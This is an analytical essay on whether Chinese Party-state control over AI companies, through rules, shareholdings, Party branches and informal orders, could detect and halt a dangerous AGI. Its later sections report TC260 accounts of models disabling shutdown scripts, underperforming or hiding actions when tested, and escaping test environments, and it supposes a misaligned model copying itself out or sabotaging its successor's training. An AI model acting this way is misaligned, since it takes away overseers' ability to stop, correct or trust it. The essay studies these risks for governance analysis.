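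China's refusal to buy some American chips also suggests that it is not in an all-out race to AGI. The host of The Cognitive Revolution asks why a country in such a race would turn down Nvidia's H20 chips when Washington was willing to sell them. China may expect a long race and prefer to build up its own chip industry rather than depend on a rival. A government that believed AGI was two years away would probably not accept the delay this causes.

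On the other side, a Politburo meeting in April 2023 called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), the usual Chinese term for AGI, although it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that does many tasks. Paul Triolo, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, told DigiChina that Chinese leaders probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat. He read Xi's call for China to master its own advanced chips and software as a sign that the contest for supremacy was under way. In 2026, Xi publicly warned about loss of control, which suggests that he takes very capable AI seriously, but he could have given that warning whether he wanted to build AGI or prevent it.

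Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, took a position between these in the same forum. She thought policymakers tacitly supported AGI as long as it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms, and she rejected the idea that the Party would forbid it out of fear. Her view fits the evidence best. There is no public evidence of a crash programme to build AGI or of an attempt to prevent it, and Liang has named AGI as his goal for years.

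"AI Plus" may help the companies reach AGI even if none of the officials who wrote it had AGI in mind. Its targets include AI agents, which are Liang's current step towards AGI. If factories and offices use agents widely, the companies that make them will get revenue, experience and a reason to buy more chips.

### What a lag of a few months means

A lag of four or five months measures how long ago American models were as good as today's Chinese ones, not how long Chinese companies will need to match today's American models. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's general score in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model. Moonshot or Zhipu would take a little under nine months if it kept to its own faster trend. K3.1 Pro matched a newer Anthropic model on AISI's simulated networks before then, so Chinese companies can catch up faster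 in a single field.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 160 on Epoch's index in June 2026, and Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. A company five months behind would have been 14 points behind in November, compared with an average gap of eight points between open and closed models since January. If AGI speeds up AI research, a lag of a few months could matter a great deal, and the leader's larger stock of chips would help it more than before.

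Still, on present trends a Chinese company could build a dangerous model less than a year after an American company does. This could happen without Xi ordering a race, because DeepSeek and Moonshot are already trying to close the gap for their own reasons. To prevent a Chinese AGI, the Party would have to decide to stop them.

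## How the Chinese state controls AI companies, and whether this slows them

The party-control argument holds only if officials can both see what AI companies are doing and stop it. Chinese officials have many ways to stop a company, but limited knowledge of what it is doing before it releases a model, so they may not learn of a danger in time to act.

### The 2023 rules on generative AI

China has no general AI law yet. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster work on one, according to PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. For now, the most important binding rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the CAC, China's internet regulator, issued with six other bodies.

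A company whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, as a popular chatbot could, must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Officials can also inspect any company the Measures cover. The company must then explain what data it trained on, how it labelled the data and how its algorithm works, and give the inspectors technical help. Officials can suspend the service if the company commits a serious violation or refuses to correct a violation.

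However, Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. For example, DeepSeek could train a model that does its engineers' jobs and use it to design the next model, which is close to its actual plan. As long as the public could not use the model, DeepSeek would not have to assess it or file it under the Measures.

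The exemption makes sense for controlling what people read, because a model can't spread banned content to the public if the public can't use it. It is much less suited to preventing loss of control, because a misaligned model could copy itself to outside computers or tamper with its successor's training while still internal. To catch this, a regulator would have to check companies earlier, for example before a very large training run. China's cybersecurity and data laws do apply to unreleased models, but they mainly protect networks, personal information and sensitive data.

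Suspending a service would not affect copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

The CAC seems to investigate the leading companies. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) relays a Gizmodo report from September that the CAC was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' prompts to Anthropic's Claude. Such an investigation could teach officials a lot about how the companies work, though here they apparently wanted to know where users' data had gone.

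### The 2026 guidelines on AI agents

In May 2026, the CAC and two economic ministries issued joint guidelines on AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents them as part of the "AI Plus" plan.

The guidelines, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, divide decisions into those only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's permission, and those it may make alone. For example, a company might let a purchasing agent compare prices freely but make it ask a manager before spending money. The guidelines also call for tools that detect, block and reverse improper behaviour, and they list "loss of operational control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning and system vulnerabilities.

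Regulators watch AI agents more closely in sensitive sectors, which Geopolitechs expects to include finance and health care. They decide what agents in these sectors may do and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For agents used in entertainment and office work, companies mostly assess themselves and report the results.

The guidelines therefore sort agents by their use rather than their capability. A modest agent that helps doctors read scans might need official testing, while a far more capable one that writes software might need only a self-assessment. An agent that helps engineers build better AI would probably also need only a self-assessment, although this use worries people most when they think about loss of control.

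Much of the text covers what officials intend to study. One item is a registration platform that would give each agent a digital identity, so officials could at least see which agents exist. Geopolitechs describes the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". China has not proposed the independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic has advocated, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Developers can choose whether to commission outside safety assessments. Officials therefore depend mostly on what a company chooses to tell them about an unreleased model.

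### The Party inside the company

The Party's constitution requires a branch in every workplace with at least three Party members, and China's company law requires companies to accommodate it. In a state-owned company, the Party committee takes part in major decisions. In a private company such as DeepSeek, the branch is responsible for checking that the company obeys the law but has no formal power to overrule the managers.

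A branch could still be a useful source of information, because a worried engineer who belonged to the Party could tell the branch, which could pass the warning up. But its members are employees, and they may not want to damage the company that pays them. They would also need to understand the problem before they could report it.

The Party also has ties to the founders. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) cites a study of China's 100 largest private companies, in which all but five of the founders or controlling owners had formal links to the party-state. Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, has sat in the national legislature, and Robin Li of the search company Baidu has sat in the main political advisory body.

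These seats give the Party some hold over the founders and make them easier for officials to reach, but the founders also use the seats to lobby. Li has pressed for rules that would let companies run driverless cars commercially, a business in which Baidu has invested heavily. Ma has submitted more than 50 proposals, many about the digital economy. Founders with this access are better placed to talk officials out of a restriction.

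### Small shareholdings with special rights

The Chinese state usually doesn't own the country's AI companies. In a European Corporate Governance Institute working paper, Cheng and Lim examine the state as an investor, a regulator and a buyer, using company reports, procurement contracts, policy documents and a few interviews. Their main sample is the 15 companies that the science ministry named as AI "national champions" between 2017 and 2019, including Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba's cloud business.

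In December 2024, the state owned an average of 6.17 per cent of these companies and had no shares in ten of them. Without Hikvision, a surveillance camera maker in which the state owned 41.6 per cent, the average would be about 3.6 per cent. The paper contains some careless errors. For instance, its text counts three companies with state shares, while its table lists five. Either way, the state typically holds a small stake or none.

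A small shareholding can still bring influence. A subsidiary of the state telecoms company China Mobile owns about 12 per cent of iFlytek, which specialises in speech recognition. This stake entitles it to nominate a director to the board committee that advises on long-term strategy, large investments and research priorities. Such a director would probably hear about a plan to spend heavily on a new model, but not that the model had behaved oddly in a recent test.

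The state can get more power from a "golden share", which is often only 1 per cent of a company but carries special rights, such as a veto over investments or the appointment of executives. A fund that the CAC controls has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. Cheng and Lim's ownership figures cover parent companies, so they miss these stakes and show no state ownership of Tencent or Alibaba Cloud. A golden share might let officials block the appointment of a reckless chief executive, but they would find it harder to block a particular experiment, because companies do not normally ask the board to approve experiments.

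Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot is on the list of champions, and many of the companies on it became known for older kinds of AI, such as face recognition. The study is therefore good evidence about how the Chinese state prefers to deal with private technology companies, but only indirect evidence about the companies most likely to build an AGI.

### Subsidies and government contracts

Local governments mostly steer AI companies by giving them money and other help. Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan a year, about $69 million, for research and training AI models. It has another 100 million for companies that use the models and 100 million for applying AI in important industries. Guizhou, a poor province with a cool climate and plenty of hydropower, has attracted data centres with cheap electricity and land.

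A famous AI company can help a local official's career, because superiors judge officials partly on economic growth and new technology. Cheng and Lim find that cities competing for such companies often relax or postpone the rules. Wuhan let Baidu run driverless taxis in 2022, before China had national laws on who was liable for an accident. Baidu had more than 400 of them there by 2024, when one hit a pedestrian. Meituan, which now also trains large AI models, tested drone deliveries in Shenzhen for about two years before the national aviation regulator approved them.

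A large data centre is hard to hide from the officials who arranged its land and power, and they could presumably cut off its electricity in an emergency. But they cannot tell from its electricity use what a company is training, and they would lose most by closing it down.

The state can learn a great deal about the products it buys. When a railway police bureau bought a face recognition system from the company Yitu, the contract required Yitu to hand over the source code, documentation and development tools, and keep no copies. Under a cloud computing contract with Sichuan province, Huawei must report serious security incidents promptly, or refund everything the province has paid and pay a penalty of 20 per cent of the contract's value. These terms are strong, but each contract covers only the product being bought, so the railway police would learn nothing from theirs about any other model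 Yitu was training.

### Who could switch an AGI off

Political scientists have long argued that authority in China is much more divided than it looks from outside. In the 1980s, Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied how China made decisions about energy, and found that ministries and provinces spent much of their time bargaining. Many had the same rank, so they could not give each other orders. If they disagreed, the matter stalled until they struck a deal or someone above them settled it. Later researchers added that people outside the government can sometimes influence the bargaining.

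Suppose that a CAC official believes a company is training a dangerous model in a data centre in Guizhou. The CAC can suspend the company's public chatbot, but the province has the same rank as a ministry and wants to keep the investment in the data centre. Other ministries may want the model for industry or defence. The official's best hope is to persuade someone senior enough to overrule them all.

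Even so, a company would almost certainly stop if Xi ordered it to, and founders have little reason to doubt this after the crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022. But a warning might have to pass through several layers of officials who would prefer not to send it on before it reached him.

Divided authority can also help. When a company needs approval from several agencies, any one of them can hold up a public release, so a later agency might stop a dangerous release even if the first missed the problem. Divided authority is a greater problem with an internal model that needs no approval, because each agency may assume that another is watching it.

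### Manus and Meta

The clearest public case of Beijing overruling an AI company is Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Manus began in Wuhan and Beijing, but in the summer of 2025 it moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations. Meta completed its purchase of Manus in December. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said on 8 January that it would look into the deal.

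In March, the authorities barred two of the founders of Manus, an AI startup, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). On 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, issued a one-line statement telling the parties to undo Meta's purchase of the company, according to Crellin's *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026).

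The law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) explains how officials chose among their powers. They considered export controls and rules on sending data abroad, but neither could reverse a change of ownership. Competition law might have done so, but only after a long review with evidence and published reasons. Foreign investment rules from 2021 let officials act on national security grounds without giving reasons. They had never before used those rules to undo a completed deal.

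China's order to unwind Meta's deal with Manus worked. By June, Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). By August, Manus was operating independently again, according to *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (CNA, 2026).

This is good evidence for one part of the party-control argument, that officials can stop a company. Manus had left the country and already sold itself to Meta, but officials still found a legal power they could use against it. The case is weaker evidence that they would notice a hidden danger, since Meta had announced the purchase publicly. They also took almost four months to issue the order, and by then Meta had begun to build Manus's technology into its own products. An order to turn off a model could come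 much faster, because nobody would have to take apart a merged company first.

### Instructions that officials do not publish

Beijing exercises much of its control over AI companies through private requests and warnings. Journalists usually learn of these from anonymous sources, so it helps to distinguish those reports from on-the-record evidence.

The travel restrictions now have a clear legal basis. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) reports that new rules on leaving and entering China took effect on 15 September 2026. The rules let the authorities stop people from going abroad if their departure might endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

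Most of what is known about how officials apply such restrictions comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that top researchers at private AI companies needed approval to travel. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, some had to give their passports to their employers because they might know state or commercial secrets. Companies sometimes presented this as their own policy and sometimes as government guidance. The practice seems to have started at DeepSeek, though accounts differ on whether that was in 2025 or early 2026. In September, Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of some executives now needed permission too, even for a short holiday.

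American investment is a similar case. According to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, the planning ministry has said publicly that it will examine foreign investment in Chinese AI companies more closely. The Next Web reports that in late April the ministry and other agencies told Moonshot, ByteDance and another developer, StepFun, to refuse American money unless they first got clearance, but it cites no published order.

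The state's dealings with companies over chips are also only partly public. In July 2025, the CAC publicly summoned Nvidia to answer questions about security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. That September, the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China.

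The newspaper had reported a month earlier, again from unnamed sources, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. Training repeatedly ran into technical problems, even with Huawei's engineers helping, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. If this account is right, an official preference for domestic chips delayed China's best-known AI company.

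Informal instructions matter to the party-control argument because they could fill the gap in the 2023 Measures. An official can phone a company about an unreleased model even though Article 2 doesn't cover it, and few Chinese founders would refuse to answer. Victor Shih's guess that someone at DeepSeek can pull the plug is therefore more believable. But the known instructions were about keeping secrets, people and companies in China, and keeping some foreign money and chips out. None was an order to stop training a model because it was dangerous.

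### How much control slows the companies

Some of these controls must burden the companies. The filing rules take up staff and time, although they apply when a company offers a service and not while it trains a model. They do not seem to cause long delays. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro about three months after K3, which would be hard if each new model waited half a year for approval.

Travel restrictions make it harder for Chinese researchers to exchange ideas with people abroad. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious young specialists may emigrate before they are important enough for the rules to apply to them. For the next few years, however, the restrictions could help Chinese AI companies keep their best people by making it harder for foreign rivals to hire them. DeepSeek may suffer less than most from isolation, since it has relied mainly on researchers from within China.

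Refusing American capital probably hurts start-ups more than large companies. ByteDance can pay for its own research, but Moonshot relies on investors. The Manus case may also discourage people from founding AI companies in China, since they now know that Beijing can block a sale to a foreign buyer.

Of these policies, the preference for Huawei's chips probably slows AI companies the most. Huawei's chips are much weaker for frontier training, so companies lose a lot of training capacity with every Nvidia chip that officials turn away. The total loss is hard to estimate because American export controls already keep the best chips out. Beijing may also think the loss is worthwhile, since orders from AI companies help Huawei improve and make China less dependent on Washington.

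The state gives companies a lot of help in return. Besides the local subsidies and cheap power, the State Council has promised in its "AI Plus" policy to supply more data, computing power and trained people, and to support open-source AI. Government contracts also pay companies to develop new technology. Cheng and Lim doubt the common claim that these contracts give companies free use of surveillance data, because the ones they read forbid it, but they accept that secret arrangements might exist.

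State support can also be wasteful. Cities have built AI industrial parks that duplicate each other and stand partly empty. SenseTime, a face recognition company that relied on city governments for much of its business, lost revenue in 2023 as city projects shrank and some public customers failed to pay. A company that follows official priorities this closely can end up building what city officials want instead of a better general model.

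DeepSeek and Moonshot are the best evidence that state control has not crippled Chinese AI. Both came within months of the American frontier with far fewer chips, while they were subject to the 2023 Measures and the Party could have closed them at any time. Neither was a national champion, so they may have succeeded because officials were paying attention to other companies. But they still had to develop under the older controls, which are therefore unlikely to have been a heavy burden.

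The newer restrictions are harder to judge. Most of those on travel, capital and foreign chips date from 2025 or 2026, after DeepSeek had become famous, so its success doesn't show that they are harmless. If a researcher decides this year not to join a Chinese company, the loss will not affect its models for some time. At present, state control probably slows the leading companies somewhat, mainly by restricting their access to foreign chips, but much less than American export controls do.

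### Controls on dangerous abilities

The rule that comes closest to dealing with dangerous abilities, such as hacking, is a draft list of export controls that the commerce and science ministries published in October 2026. The list covers 23 AI technologies, and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that it would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding security flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds that China would not export the core technology of models trained on its most sensitive data, or of agents that serve its defence and central government.

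The draft shows that officials can identify a dangerous ability and write a rule about it, but the rule governs who gets the technology. A Chinese company could still develop a model that writes malicious code, as long as it did not export the technology behind it. The ministries seem mainly worried about losing valuable secrets and what foreigners might do with them.

The draft also contains large exemptions for the models themselves. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through an online service. Open-source releases would get licences automatically, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Within a week of the draft's publication, DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed the registration for releasing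 models openly. In November, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, despite that model's skill at hacking.

The agent guidelines mention automated attacks and loss of control, and the CAC has sponsored safety frameworks that discuss both. But neither the guidelines nor the 2023 Measures set a level of ability at which a company must tell the authorities or stop training. A company could build a model that was better at hacking than any human, let only its own engineers use it, and not tell the authorities, all without breaking these rules.

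## What Chinese leaders mean by stability and control

The party-control argument assumes that China's leaders rank keeping power above winning in AI, and recognise that an AGI nobody can control would threaten their power. Chinese officials often say that AI must be "safe and controllable", but this supports the two assumptions less than it seems to. The Chinese words have several meanings, and for years the officials who used them mostly had dangers other than uncontrollable AGI in mind.

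### Safe, secure and controllable

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may want to prevent a catastrophe, protect a model from hackers, or keep a chatbot off forbidden political topics. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) writes "safety/security" wherever the context leaves the meaning open.

In March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China released a series of standards in the name of AI safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) finds that they closely match the Party's existing system of information control.

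"Controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) is just as ambiguous. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China needed "independent and controllable" (自主可控) AI hardware and software. DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* explains that "independent" here clearly means free of troublesome foreign dependencies. By that standard, a model that needs Nvidia's chips is not fully controllable, even if it reliably follows its operators' instructions.

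How one reads *anquan* can change the meaning of a whole sentence. In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026), TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, says it follows the principle of 强化风险意识、确保安全可控, or "strengthening risk awareness and ensuring that AI is *anquan* and controllable". Daily News' *Xi offers four observations on AI development governance* (2026) uses almost exactly the same words to summarise one of Xi's points in a July 2026 speech.

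A propaganda official could take the sentence to mean that models must not spread banned ideas. To a network engineer, it could mean that nobody should be able to hack a model or poison its training data, and to an industrial planner, that China should make its own chips. An alignment researcher would want people to be able to correct the model and turn it off. If a company trained a model on Huawei's chips, protected it well from hackers and taught it the Party's position on Taiwan, but the model disabled the program that is supposed to shut it down, it would meet everyone's requirements except the alignment researcher's.

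The rest of the framework doesn't settle which reading is right, because TC260 includes all of these dangers. It classes foreign export controls, which can cut off China's supply of chips and software, as an "inherent" safety risk of AI, in the same category as models that deceive their testers.

### Balancing development with security

Chinese officials usually mention *anquan* together with development and say the country must balance the two. Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in July 2025 that finding this balance urgently required "further consensus from the entire society", according to SpaceDaily.

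The formula allows almost any policy. Chinese policy advisers often quote an old Party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". If that is true, delaying a new model is itself a security risk. In Framework 3.0, TC260 gives development and safety equal weight, but in the same sentence it makes innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and risk prevention the starting point and goal. An official could quote this sentence to justify either delaying a model or speeding it up.

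Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang made a similar point at Davos in January 2025, when he said that a driver cannot step on the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. Victor Shih took the speech as a sign that the Party will develop brakes for AI. He is probably right, but Ding was also presenting those controls as a way to develop AI faster.

Stability is a broader goal than safety. The Party uses the term to cover public order, steady employment and its own hold on power. Mass unemployment or a long period of weak growth could therefore threaten stability as much as an AI that criticised the Party. A leader who cares above all about stability has reasons both to restrain AI and to promote it.

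### How loss of control entered official documents

Chinese scientists were discussing loss of control before the leadership was. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper about an AGI that improves itself until it far surpasses people. He and his co-authors argued that, without countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Gao had led the Politburo's first study session on AI in 2018. That was before the paper, so it is not evidence that he gave the leaders this warning, but it shows that he had access to them. In 2024 he said that AGI was a distant possibility.

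A committee of the science ministry used the phrase "always under human control" in ethical norms it issued in 2021. Xi adopted it in October 2023 in his Global AI Governance Initiative. In July 2024, the Party's leaders held their Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy, and called in its decision for a system to oversee AI *anquan* (safety or security). They listed this after food safety, drug safety and biological threats, and dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concludes that they had in mind large-scale dangers to the public, not forbidden speech. But an official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, and left out the extreme risks that worry AI safety researchers.

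TC260 was much more explicit that September in the document translated in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). According to The Straits Times, the committee could not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and might then compete with people for control.

In the 2025 revision, TC260 added that an AI's intelligence might first make a sudden and unexpected "leap". It also adopted "trusted application, preventing loss of control" as a principle. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the proposed countermeasures, which include "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. People were to keep the final say at critical stages. An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained the new principle was meant to guard against threats to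 human survival.

Both of those versions treated loss of control mainly as a future possibility. In version 3.0, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate. It says the possibility that this will outrun people's ability to foresee and control it "requires attention and vigilance" (需要予以关注和警惕).

The committee also describes reports that some models altered or disabled shutdown scripts so that they could keep working, that some deliberately did worse or hid what they had done when they noticed they were in a test, and that others broke out of their test environments into real outside systems to get a better score. TC260 warns that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a model and harder to trust safety tests. It also says that a model with too little alignment in training may fail to internalise safety rules, which is very close to what researchers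 elsewhere call misalignment.

None of the three frameworks is binding. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called version 3.0 a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies, and said that companies that follow it may also win their customers' trust. A company could ignore it without breaking the law, but the CAC might disapprove.

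The CAC seems to like this method. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that the agency has not rushed to issue further binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

Guidance can turn into rules fairly quickly in China. Within four months of the first framework, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second framework, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. But the standards that had taken effect by October 2025 included ones for labelling AI-generated content, which again concerns what people see online. Sheehan and Singer expect content control to remain the main concern of binding regulation.

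### What Xi and Chen were worried about

In January 2026, Xi warned a Politburo study session about loss of control in future technologies generally. On 17 July, he applied the warning to AI at the World AI Conference, where he also distinguished inherent risks, which come from the technology itself, from secondary risks, which come from its effects.

Specialists disagree about what Xi had in mind. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a "subtle but meaningful" change. She argues that when Chinese models were well behind, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating the products built on them was enough. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, officials have more reason to worry about the models themselves. Xi's mention of inherent risks fits this reading, and Arcesati agrees that it could reflect concern about unpredictable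 behaviour.

Lu also thinks that China wants to be a credible leader of global AI governance, which requires it to take other countries' worries seriously. The setting of Xi's speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), supports her view. He was addressing an international conference, and a Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization was launched alongside it. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China sees the new organization as a bid to compete with the United States for influence and to attract developing countries to Chinese AI.

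Arcesati offers a third interpretation. The day before the speech, the Party's leading theory journal published an essay that described human control as preserving human judgement and authority in a world full of AI. Doctors who approved whatever an AI recommended would lack this kind of control, even if the AI were perfectly aligned. Arcesati thinks it is still unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the way AI safety researchers do.

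These readings are compatible, and each is probably partly true. Diplomacy alone is a poor explanation, because Xi had already raised loss of control at a Politburo session, and TC260 seems to write mainly for readers at home. It released the 2025 framework during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, although the United Nations General Assembly was meeting the following week. TC260's list of model behaviours is also too specific to be only a diplomatic gesture. But the list is better evidence of what the government's expert advisers think than of what Xi thinks, since he may never have read it.

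Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on 13 September 2026, one day before TC260 released version 3.0. He began with political security, which in Party language means above all the security of the Party's rule. The Straits Times reports that he warned of serious risks to China's critical infrastructure from advanced American models, naming Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. That threat would exist even if the models did exactly what their operators wanted. Chen called for much stronger AI *anquan*, but someone worried only about this threat might conclude that China needed its own model like Mythos.

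The evidence therefore supports the modest form of the second premise fairly well. By 2026, China's top leader and its main AI regulator had both said that people could lose control of AI. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's, and Xi is very unlikely to have missed this.

But Max Tegmark's version of the argument depends on leaders believing that nobody could control an AGI, and these documents suggest that they don't. Circuit breakers, monitoring and emergency plans are precautions for people who intend to keep building. A leader who took TC260's advice would probably think of loss of control much as governments that build nuclear power stations think of a meltdown, as a terrible accident that good engineering can make very unlikely.

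### When stability and growth conflict

Chinese leaders' actions when control conflicted with other goals are better evidence of their priorities than their statements. The Carnegie Endowment divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods and argues that the state tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak.

From 2017 to early 2020, the government wanted to catch up, so it encouraged investment and regulated very little. China's share of global equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017.

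The crackdown on technology companies followed. Officials halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, at the last minute. They fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in the United States. The government destroyed most of the for-profit tutoring industry, which had been worth tens of billions of dollars. Many in the Party believed China had largely caught up with the United States in AI because its companies dominated the world market for face recognition. The economy grew by 8.4 per cent in 2021, so the leaders thought it could withstand the damage.

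ChatGPT came out in November 2022, at a bad time for the Chinese economy. Growth that year fell to 3.1 per cent, and people protested in the streets against the zero-COVID policy. By June 2023, youth unemployment had reached 21.3 per cent.

The CAC's first draft of its generative AI rules, in April 2023, would have required all of a model's training data and output to be true and accurate, an almost impossible standard. Chinese scholars objected in public, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version was considerably softer. The economic planning ministry signed it directly after the CAC, which is a sign of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy. Companies filed 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 in 2023.

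DeepSeek's success in early 2025 began the fourth period, in which the two pressures conflict. Chinese AI looked strong but the economy was weak, and venture capital funding for AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter. The Carnegie researchers did not claim to know which pressure would have the stronger effect.

So far the answer has been mixed. Officials have restricted researchers' travel and reversed the sale of Manus to Meta, but in their guidelines on AI agents they chose to let companies deploy agents first and to regulate them along the way. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) notes that the government's tone on AI in its new Five-Year Plan is "remarkably subdued", although Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 smartest language models as of that March.

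It's hard to tell whether technological confidence or economic growth mattered more, because there are only four periods and the two rose and fell roughly together for much of that time. In the first period, however, officials regulated lightly because they thought China was behind in AI, even though the economy was growing at about 6.5 per cent a year. This is some evidence that technological confidence matters more. If it does, China could loosen its controls in a race for AGI that it seemed to be losing.

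However, the leaders did not give up much in 2023. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so an occasional forbidden answer about Tiananmen is far less dangerous to the Party than a social media post shared by millions. The Carnegie researchers suggest that officials may have relaxed partly because they realised this. Leaders who will tolerate a few bad answers might not tolerate a serious chance of losing control of an AGI. We can't tell from the 2020s, because China's leaders have never had to make that choice.

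### Jobs

More recently, leaders have accepted slower progress for the sake of stable employment. In 2026, the authorities publicised court rulings that protected workers whose employers had replaced them with AI. Scanlon (2026), in *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions*, argues that concern about stable employment limits how fast China can adopt AI. The government is therefore restraining AI adoption while also promoting it through its "AI Plus" plan.

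TC260 warned in its 2025 framework that AI could sharply reduce demand for traditional labour. China's leaders may also find it hard to tell how angry people are. Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that the country's public debate about AI is quiet because of "control, not consent". A government that silences complaints gets less warning of unrest, which is a reason to protect jobs early.

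The rulings are good evidence that the leaders will give up some speed for stability. But the rulings only limit what employers may do with existing AI. A court could order a company to compensate a translator it had replaced with AI, for example, but the rulings wouldn't stop DeepSeek or another laboratory from training an AGI.

### Control, safety and speed

Channing Lee, who has written on the subject for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that China's debate is about how to weigh control against speed, while America's is about safety and speed. This is a good description of 2023, when Chinese officials were deciding how much control over content to give up so that companies could catch up.

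Lee's distinction fits less well now that TC260 is writing about models that sabotage their own shutdown. On loss of control, the two debates are about much the same thing, because an AI that nobody can stop threatens both safety and the Party's control. They differ more over dangers that don't threaten the Party. If a Chinese open-weight model helped criminals abroad break into hospitals, that would be a serious safety failure, but the Party would lose very little control at home. The distinction suggests that Beijing would be slower to act on a danger like that.

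The first premise, that Chinese leaders rank power above winning in AI, is probably true. They wiped out most of an industry and humbled the country's richest companies when they thought the Party's authority was at stake, and nothing in the later loosening suggests that they would knowingly sacrifice the Party's rule for a better model. But the premise is only partly reassuring, because the leaders also believe that growth and technological strength support the Party's rule. In 2021 they thought protecting their power required restraining technology companies, but in 2023 they thought it required helping them. If China were a few months behind in a race for AGI and its economy were weak, the same wish to stay in power could lead them to relax their controls.

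## Whether Party control would detect and stop a misaligned model

Even if China's leaders would shut down any AI that threatened the Party, someone would first have to detect that a model was misaligned and report it, and someone with the authority to act would have to believe the report. It would also have to be still possible to halt the system when the order came.

Being very good at halting models can't make up for failing at an earlier step, such as detecting the danger. If the Party had a 99 per cent chance of halting any model it wanted to, but only a 20 per cent chance of finding out that a model was dangerous, it would stop fewer than 20 per cent of dangerous models.

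The steps also have to happen quickly enough. People who miss one warning sign may catch the next. If engineers have a one in ten chance of noticing a problem each week, they have about a 65 per cent chance of noticing it within ten weeks. But noticing it only helps if the model is still on the company's own computers by then.

### A public chatbot that spreads banned content

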